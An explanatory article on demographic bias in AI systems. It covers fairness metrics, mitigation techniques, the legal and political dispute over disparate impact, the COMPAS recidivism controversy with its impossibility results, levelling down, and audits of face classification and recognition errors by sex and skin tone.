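# Reducing demographic bias in AI systems, and the argument that such efforts overreach

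## What bias in AI means, how it is reduced and what critics object to

Demographic bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic difference in how a system scores, recognises, depicts or selects people from different demographic groups. Bias mitigation is any change to such a system's data, training, outputs or use that is meant to reduce those differences. Research on mitigation grew quickly in the late 2010s. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, counted fewer than ten papers a year up to 2016, 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. The work has since become the subject of a political dispute. Some critics say it distorts facts or puts other groups at a disadvantage, while others say it leaves the real inequalities unchanged.

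### A hiring example

Suppose an employer uses a program to screen 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The program recommends 50 from group A and 30 from group B, so the selection rates are 50% and 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. Under the wording in force at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If 50 of 100 applicants are selected from one group and 30 of 100 from another, a gap that large would arise by chance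 less than once in a hundred times. With ten applicants in each group, selecting 5 and 3 gives the same ratio but could easily be luck. The EEOC has put rescission of the guidelines on its regulatory agenda, according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines is already before the White House.

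The ratio alone does not show why the gap exists. If the program marks people down for belonging to group B, that is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. The law restricts discrimination based on these attributes, which include race, sex, age and disability. The program may instead have no information about group membership but reward something that fewer people in group B have, such as an unbroken employment record. That is disparate impact, in which a neutral rule or system harms one group more than another, whatever the intent.

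The US Supreme Court read disparate impact into employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps a claim now follows. The complainant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

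Other measures of fairness depend on whether the program predicts well. Suppose the employer could find out who would do the job well, including among the people it turned away:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Program recommends | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, would do the job well | 40 | 24 |
| Program turns down | 50 | 70 |
| Of these, would have done the job well | 10 | 14 |

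The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the system predicts. Here it is 50% in group A and 38% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags. It is 20% in group A (10 of the 50 weak candidates) and about 10% in group B (6 of 62). A system is calibrated if a given score means the same probability of the outcome in every group. This program is calibrated, since a recommendation means an 80% chance of good work in either group and a rejection means a 20% chance.

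Yet the same program rejects 37% of the good candidates in group B and only 20% of those in group A. A defender can cite the program's calibration and a critic can cite the rejected candidates, and both sets of figures are correct. Better engineering will not always resolve this disagreement, because researchers have proved that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups when their base rates differ.

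### Where bias enters

A screening program of this kind learns from records of past employees. If nearly all of those employees came from group A, the records contain little evidence about which signs of ability matter in group B, so the program's predictions for that group will be worse.

The choice of target causes a different problem. Personnel files do not record whether someone would do a job well, so the developer must substitute something the firm did record, such as whether a person stayed for two years. If people in group B left more often because they worked night shifts, the program will mark down new applicants from group B even for a day job. If the target is a manager's rating, the program learns the manager's preferences along with the employee's performance, and more ratings from the same managers will not separate the two.

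Bias can also enter or leave a language model during post-training, the stage that teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Before this stage, the base model, trained only to predict text, absorbs the associations in that text. Post-training can weaken those associations, but it can also produce overcorrection, a mitigation that leaves a disparity in the opposite direction. How people use a system also matters. A recruiter who treats a rough score as a strict cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in hires.

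Biased AI can cause allocative harm, by affecting who gets a job, a loan or medical care, or representational harm, by affecting how people see a group. StereoSet, a widely used test for language models, concerns representational harm. One item compares the probabilities a model assigns to two continuations of "My neighbor is Hispanic", one saying that the neighbour speaks no English and the other that he went to college and teaches. Such a sentence does not deprive anyone of a job, and an impact ratio cannot measure its harm. A model that screens applicants may cause both kinds of harm.

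### How developers reduce bias

For systems that sort people into classes, the research literature distinguishes three places to intervene. Before training, developers can reweight or rebalance the data, for example by making each successful employee from group B count for more. During training, they can add a fairness penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training drives down, so that

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups,

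where λ sets how much predictive accuracy they will give up for a smaller gap. After training, they can leave the model alone and apply group-specific thresholds, accepting a lower score from one group than from another.

Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues reviewed, 212 applied methods during training, 123 before it and 56 after it, and 70 combined approaches. The choice often depends on which parts of the system people can access. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) recommends changing the data when people have access to it but may not have access to the model, whereas most methods that adjust outputs work with any model. An employer that buys a finished product may be able to adjust only its outputs. In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids the most direct adjustment, which is to use different cutoff scores by race or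 sex on employment tests.

Generative models, which produce text or images, allow other ways to reduce bias. The simplest is an instruction in the prompt, such as a request to treat all genders equally. Developers can also train the model further on chosen examples, or edit the internal representations through which it processes text.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried both prompting and editing. For one form of editing they fed a model pairs of phrases such as "He is" and "She is", subtracted one internal vector from the other, and extracted the main direction *v* along which such differences vary. While the model ran, they removed that direction from each internal vector *h*:

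h′ = h − α · proj_v(h),

where proj_v(h) is the part of *h* that lies along *v*, and α = 1 removes all of it. Another method, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights so that stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences become equally probable, with a second term in the loss to preserve its other predictions.

Across ten models, the targeted bias sometimes fell, but often a different bias grew or the model became less coherent, meaning less able to prefer a sensible continuation to an irrelevant one such as "Dogs have funny tails." The models were small, with one to seven billion parameters, and the religion results rest on only 78 test items, so the side effects may be larger or smaller in leading systems. Researchers also have to choose how strongly to edit a model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses 7,000 sentence pairs to find a direction for reducing bias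 against the dialect, then compares six strengths of steering along it by how much each reduces bias and how much it damages the model's command of language.

### The case that mitigation overreaches

Many critics connect this technical work with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, which try to widen representation and reduce discrimination in organisations through measures such as broader recruitment, staff training or targets for workforce make-up. In March 2025 the US House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies about past efforts to "advance equity" in AI. *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias*, an Associated Press report published in The Star, described this as a possible second reckoning for companies that had already retreated from their workplace programmes.

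Critics argue that bias mitigation falsifies facts, discriminates in reverse, reduces accuracy, and hands contested value judgements to unaccountable people. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Critics who say that mitigation falsifies facts want a system to describe the world as it is, including where groups differ. Their best-known example is the racially diverse Nazi soldiers that Google's Gemini drew in 2024, and President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" in the federal government reflects the same concern. Researchers who favour fairness work have found errors of this sort too. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that Anthropic's Claude described the military's fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Gemini proposed the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of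 China. They trace the errors to a definition of bias as any difference between groups, which they found in 32 of 37 existing fairness tests for language models. Such tests miss difference awareness, a model's ability to treat groups differently where facts, law or context call for it. The researchers propose a better definition of fairness, which differs from what the political critics want.

The fullest statement of the reverse discrimination charge is a June 2026 opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law. The office argues that nearly every job qualification affects groups differently, so an employer who fears liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven broke the ban on disparate treatment when it discarded a promotion exam because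 white firefighters had done better on it. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in that case that disparate-impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales". In the Justice Department's announcement of the opinion, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the EEOC's approach "fosters the very discrimination its guidelines seek to address."

The office also holds that a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that standard, reweighting training data to narrow a racial gap would be suspect even if the finished program never received anyone's race. Supporters of disparate-impact law respond by citing *Griggs*, where the Court held that good intentions do not excuse requirements that work as "built-in headwinds" against a group and are unrelated to the job. The office's opinion does not amend the statute or end private claims or claims under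 state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. But a presidential order of April 2025 had already directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

The hiring example illustrates the critics' objection that reducing bias can lower accuracy. To raise the impact ratio from 0.6 to 0.8, the employer must accept ten more people from group B. The program gives all 70 rejected applicants in that group the same score, so the employer can only pick at random, and about two of the ten will do the job well. Because the other eight will not, correct decisions fall from 160 of 200 to 154. A score that distinguished between these applicants would reduce the loss. The calculation also assumes that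 the employer knows who would do well. If the records hold only managers' ratings, "accuracy" means agreement with the managers, and a program that departs from biased ratings may appear less accurate even if it chooses better workers. When the bias comes from unrepresentative data, more data on the underrepresented group can both improve accuracy and narrow the gap between groups.

The objection about value judgements would apply even if mitigation had no other drawbacks. Someone has to decide which groups to compare, which measure to equalise and how large a gap to tolerate. Critics say that engineers and policy staff at a few companies now make these choices for millions of people who did not elect them and often cannot find out what they chose. Tests for bias also depend on such choices. DiscrimEval, a test of language models' decisions, is based on the assumption that one should be equally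 willing to approve a loan for, or go on a date with, people who differ only in age, gender or race. Wang and colleagues regard the part about dating as too strict. They separate descriptive tests, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, which rest on values that their makers should state and that others may contest. One of their own normative tests is about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into particular occupations, a question on which American voters disagree. Leaving a model unmitigated does not avoid the problem, since its behaviour then reflects whatever data the developer happened to collect and whatever responses it happened to reward.

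### The complaint that mitigation is cosmetic

Other critics think that developers have done too little, and that much of their work improves a measurement more than the system. The computer scientists Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, whose finding Chand and colleagues cite, made an early technical version of this complaint. They examined methods that remove a gender direction from the vectors representing words, a technique that later led to the editing of language models. The methods removed the direction, but words with the same stereotyped associations still clustered together, so a system could still use those associations.

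Mitigation methods that work in research may also fail to help the people they are meant for. Researchers often test these methods on public datasets, and Hort and colleagues caution that the results might not transfer to real applications. An employer could raise the impact ratio of its screening program to 0.8 and still let interviewers reject the additional candidates.

Some critics object more broadly to treating every group alike regardless of context. Wang and colleagues draw on scholars who argue that a system that ignores race or gender also ignores past discrimination, and so makes present gaps look like innate differences. They also note that a test that scores the same insult as equally harmful to every group will miss the greater damage it can do to a group that already faces the stereotype. Those who complain of false facts also object to treating every group alike, but many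 of these broader critics want developers to take more account of race and sex, which the Office of Legal Counsel regards as wrong in the first place.

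## The COMPAS risk score and the conflict between definitions of fairness

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists reported that it was biased against black defendants, which its vendor, Northpointe, denied. Both sides had their main figures right but used different measures of fairness. Researchers soon proved that the two measures conflict, and their work widened the dispute from one product to what makes a prediction fair and how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

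### What ProPublica measured and how Northpointe replied

Most defendants who enter jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire. It covers topics such as earlier arrests, crime among friends and family, employment, housing and drug use, but not race. Most of its 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used to calculate the risk score, according to *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 statement by equivant, the newer trading name of Northpointe. COMPAS gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial, while some other places also use them in sentencing and parole.

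The journalists worked for ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated both medium and high scores as flagging a risk of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's guide, both drew more interest from supervision agencies than low scores did.

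| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the middle two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged as higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have received a low score.

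Northpointe relied on the last row, which shows that a flag was followed by a new arrest about as often for white defendants as for black ones. A judge could therefore give a flag the same weight in either case. In a critique, the company said that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The individual scores were also calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that 60% of white and 61% of black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

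Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica answered that the gap widened when only high scores counted. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a high score. ProPublica also cited the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a flag raises the odds that someone will reoffend. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, so a flag was less informative about black defendants. ProPublica wrongly inferred from this that flagged white defendants were more likely to reoffend than flagged black defendants. In its own table, flagged black defendants reoffended more often, because black defendants had a higher base rate of reoffending.

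ProPublica matched COMPAS scores to criminal records and found matching errors in about 4% of a random sample of 400 cases. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in how the journalists had built their two-year files, which many later studies reused. The exact rearrest rates are therefore somewhat uncertain.

### Why both sides could be right

The gap in false positive rates follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR (false negative rate) the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score catches (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

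FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. If PPV is the same in two groups but *p* differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same.

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people, and the groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. In the first group, 600 people reoffend and the score flags 390 of them. For 60% of its flags to be correct, it must also flag 260 of the 600 people who do not reoffend, or 43%. In the second group, 480 people reoffend. The score flags 312 of them, along with 208 of the 720 people who do not reoffend, or 29%. This gap in false positive rates can appear even if the score does not use race.

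An agency that wants equal false positive rates must let either PPV or the share of reoffenders missed differ between the groups. It could keep PPV at 0.6 in both groups and bring the higher false positive rate down to 29%, but the score would then miss 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Chouldechova estimated that the same adjustment in the Broward data would miss about 70% of black reoffenders. The agency could instead let PPV differ, so that a flag would indicate a different risk depending on the defendant's race. Chouldechova thought this might be preferable in some cases.

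Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that express probabilities. A score can be calibrated in each group, give reoffenders the same average score in both groups, and give non-reoffenders the same average score in both groups only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

The proof is short. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Then

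(1 − p) × x + p × y = p.

If *x* and *y* must be the same in both groups, this equation has to hold for two different values of *p*. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have other solutions, though one is to give everybody the same score, which would be useless to a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's own estimates, so abandoning software would not avoid it.

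### Different thresholds for different groups

An agency that decides error rates matter most can equalise them by setting a separate score threshold for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two standards for setting these thresholds. Equal opportunity requires that people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay, have the same chance of getting it in every group. Equalised odds also requires that people who do not deserve it have the same chance of getting it in every group. Separate thresholds are enough for equal opportunity, but equalised odds may also require some randomness, so that two people from the same group with the same score can receive different decisions.

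Hardt and colleagues tested equal opportunity and equalised odds on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A lender that used one cutoff for all races kept 99.3% of the greatest possible profit. Equal opportunity left 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2%, and equal approval rates across races 69.8%. Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in making the lender bear this loss, since a lender that loses money through poor predictions about one group has a reason to collect better data on it.

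In criminal justice, some of the harm from fairness rules falls on victims of crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the safest way to equalise either detention rates or false positive rates across races is to use a different risk threshold for each race. They then used records of 3,377 Broward County defendants to estimate how each fairness rule would compare with a single threshold chosen for public safety alone. For this, they trained their own model to predict a new arrest for violent crime and assumed that the county would always detain 30% of defendants.

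| Fairness rule | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Because the number of detainees is fixed, jailing a lower-risk person means releasing a higher-risk one. The objection that mitigation reduces accuracy is therefore a serious one here. But the single threshold would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

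These figures come from a simulation on past records, and no court tested the rules on new defendants. The calculation gives every detention the same weight and leaves out long-term effects, such as jail's effect on a person's later prospects. It also treats each defendant's risk as fixed, although a county could try to lower it by offering services to the people it releases. Race-specific thresholds would also face a legal obstacle, because US courts treat government decisions based explicitly on race as suspect.

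### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

The theorems don't settle whether each of the conflicting measures deserves equal weight. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that equal error rates are a poor goal even before considering the trade-offs. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same threshold to everyone, so that two people with the same risk receive the same treatment. Error rates will still differ, because they average over everyone above or below the threshold, and one group may have more people far above it than another. These averages therefore reveal little about how the system treats people at the threshold, where discrimination would show, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

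They illustrate the point with a change in policing. Suppose prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve black people. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so the court releases them. The false positive rate for black defendants falls, because the number of people wrongly detained stays the same while the number who do not reoffend grows. In the worked example above, 300 such arrests would lower the higher rate from 43% to 29%, making the two groups' rates equal without freeing anyone the court previously detained.

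Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that equalising error rates can harm the group it is meant to protect. In the Broward data, equal error rates require a stricter threshold for white defendants and a more lenient one for black defendants. Some low-risk white defendants would go to jail. Some high-risk black defendants would go free, and if their victims mostly live in the same communities, black residents would suffer more crime. Both groups could then be worse off than under a single threshold. This conclusion depends on the assumption that detention does the same harm to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining black defendants might do more harm to society, which could justify different thresholds.

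Ignoring a protected attribute can make a risk score both less accurate and less fair. Women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who read the same score the same way for both sexes would be too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court upheld the practice in 2016. Northpointe also sells a version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

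Calibration, the measure that defenders of COMPAS relied on, can also conceal discrimination. A bank could judge every applicant by postcode and ignore income and credit history. If black and white residents of the same area defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated. The bank could still use the scores to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. The calibration of COMPAS scores is evidence against one kind of bias, but it does not rule out that the developer omitted information that would have distinguished lower-risk black defendants from higher-risk ones.

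The philosopher Brian Hedden took the criticism of fairness measures further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He considered eleven proposed measures and argued that none of them, except perhaps calibration, is a requirement of fairness. In his example, each person holds a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. Nobody could make better predictions, and the program applies the same rule to everyone.

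The people are then divided between two rooms. In room A, twelve coins have a 75% chance of heads and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. Each room should produce ten heads and ten tails. The program will wrongly predict heads for about three of the ten tails in room A and four of the ten in room B. It will miss about one of the ten heads in room A and four in room B. The error rates differ even though the base rates are equal, yet it would be odd to say that the program is unfair to people because of their room. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of bias, so an audit like ProPublica's can still be useful, but his argument implies that it cannot establish unfairness by itself.

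Critics doubt that this argument about coins applies to people. Corinna Hertweck and three other researchers wrote a reply, which she summarises in *People are not coins* (2023). The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a risk score depends on what other people with similar characteristics did. The researchers argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints, so a constraint that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for defendants.

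Loi, Herlitz and Heidari focus on the decision that follows a prediction. They hold that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes do not have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. The right measure therefore depends on a moral judgement about which features those are. If people are entitled to release because they will not reoffend, those people should face the same chance of wrongful detention whatever their race, which is ProPublica's measure. If a court may detain people for the risk that the evidence shows, people with the same estimated risk should be treated alike, which favours a single threshold.

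### What arrest records leave out

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute measured reoffending by new arrests, but many offences never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to catch offenders in one group, that group will appear to have a higher base rate even if its members behave no differently.

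The difference could be large enough to create the whole conflict in the worked example. Suppose 60% of people in each group reoffend, but police arrest five in six reoffenders in one group and two in three in the other. The recorded rates are then 50% and 40%. A score calibrated to arrests would overstate the difference in how the groups behave, and its defenders could not use its calibration to answer the charge of bias. ProPublica's figures have the same problem, since some people it counted as false positives may have reoffended without being caught.

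Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that arrest records can exaggerate the risk of minority defendants, especially for minor drug crimes. They suggest predicting arrests for violent offences instead, where researchers believe the distortion is smaller. In Broward County, police still rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel take this gap as a sign of a real difference, and add that past social and economic discrimination produces such differences. Policing could therefore explain much of the gap for minor offences and less of it for violence. The rearrest data cannot show how much, because they omit people the police did not catch.

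Arrests are also an input to the predictions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that black defendants are more likely to have prior arrests, which strongly predict another arrest. Where police patrol more heavily, a person can build up a longer record for the same conduct, and so receive a higher score and spend more time in jail. ProPublica reported that Eric Holder, then US attorney general, had warned in 2014 that risk scores might worsen unjust disparities in the justice system. People who share this concern hold that a wrongful detention does more damage in a community that has already lost many people to jail, and that a calculation that treats every detention as equally harmful omits this added damage.

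Differences in criminal records do not explain all of the gap in errors. Chouldechova found that the gap persisted among people with few earlier offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

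How much harm the gap does depends on what a court does with the scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which people with a flag receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups in average penalty is then

(maximum penalty − minimum penalty) × (difference in false positive rates).

In the worked example, the false positive rates differ by about 14 percentage points. If a flag means 60 days in jail and no flag means release, people who would not have reoffended spend almost nine more days in jail on average if they belong to the group with the higher rate. If a flag instead leads to help with housing or treatment, it may be a benefit, and the concern becomes the people the score misses. A court can therefore reduce the harm of unequal errors by changing what a flag leads to, even if the score stays the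 same and the theorems still hold. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues more broadly for shifting the focus from formal equality in predictions to substantive equality in people's lives.

### Equality by making some people worse off

A requirement of equal rates does not specify how a developer should equalise them. In the worked example, the false positive rates are 43% and 29%. A court could raise the lower rate to 43% by wrongly flagging another 104 people in that group, but this would not help anyone in the other group.

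Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to narrowing the gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. They call this levelling down, a term from a debate in political philosophy over whether equality has any value when it benefits nobody. They accept some losses for a better-off group, since helping one group sometimes requires taking something from another. Many common fairness methods allow levelling down because they reward a smaller difference between groups, whatever happens to the people in them.

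Corbett-Davies and Goel had produced a similar result with the Broward data by deliberately making predictions worse. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their model scored 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so poorer information about black defendants did not explain their higher false positive rate. They then made the model worse at distinguishing low-risk from high-risk black defendants until it met the fairness standard of equal false positive rates for both groups. This lowered accuracy for black defendants to 0.57, and the black defendants the model would detain were no longer the most dangerous ones.

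Suppose a medical program finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. If the developer levels down by reducing the higher figure to 70%, the program misses 20 more of every 100 cancers in the first group and finds no more in the second. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this harms people arbitrarily, shows too little concern for either group, and wastes an opportunity to reduce real inequality. They also find it hard to reconcile with many theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worst off. In their view, levelling down is rarely justifiable in practice, and fairness researchers do not usually report the information needed to justify it.

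The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which are about being treated worse than others, from complaints that do not depend on how anyone else fares. A patient whose cancer is missed by a diagnostic program has a complaint of the second kind, even if the program misses as many cancers in other groups.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up", which means setting a minimum standard that the system must meet for every group. A hospital might require its cancer program to find at least 85% of cases in each group. It could raise the rate for a group below that minimum by collecting more data, or by sending more people in that group for further tests and accepting more false alarms. For a score like COMPAS, the equivalent would be a maximum rate of wrongful flags for every group, such as 30%. In ProPublica's figures for Broward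 County, the rate for white defendants was already below that limit. To meet it for black defendants, the county would need better predictions or a higher threshold, and a higher threshold would mean releasing some people who go on to reoffend. The county could not meet the limit by jailing more low-risk white defendants.

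## Face recognition: error rates by sex and skin tone

Face analysis software offers a practical test of levelling up. Whether two photographs show the same person has a correct answer, so an algorithm could in principle be right about everyone. Since 2018 several developers have greatly reduced errors for the people their products served worst, with little sign of worse results for anyone else.

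Public debate often confuses sex classification with face recognition. Sex classification guesses from one photograph whether a person is male or female, while face recognition compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. The best-known audit of bias tested sex classification, but police use face recognition to search for suspects.

### The Gender Shades audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. In one US government set, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so misclassifying a third of them would add only about 1.5 percentage points to a product's overall error rate.

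The researchers therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

| Faces misclassified in 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
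| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at the 437 South African politicians, whose photographs were of consistent quality. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on the men or the lighter-skinned women in that group but misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not be the whole cause. The researchers suggest it may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training images.

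Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test with versions available in August 2018. All three companies in the original audit had released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. These results suggest that public criticism prompted the improvements, but they do not prove it, because the researchers had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos to show whether they had also improved.

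Some people had blamed the original errors on the way dark skin reflects light. Buolamwini replied that the laws of physics had not changed between the two tests. "What did change is they made it a priority," she said, according to AI News.

### How face recognition makes mistakes

A face recognition algorithm converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. It can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches.

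Most systems apply one threshold to everyone. If an algorithm gives pairs of different people higher similarity scores in one group than in another, the first group will have more false matches. The harm from an error depends on how the system is used. When face recognition unlocks a phone, a false non-match inconveniences the owner, while a false match lets a stranger in. When a stadium compares visitors with a watchlist, a false match can lead security staff to detain an innocent person.

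A watchlist search compares one photograph with a whole gallery, so small error rates add up. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match for a person who is not in a gallery of *N* people is

1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ,

which is close to *N* × false match rate when that product is small.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests these algorithms, gives an example in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). A gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women, 1 in 10 million between two men, and zero between a woman and a man. If an operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 180 of the women and 8 of the men will produce a false match, even though women make up a fifth of the gallery.

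### What NIST's tests found

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots and photographs from immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. The rates were two to five times as high for women as for men, and higher for children and elderly people than for middle-aged adults. In mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates.

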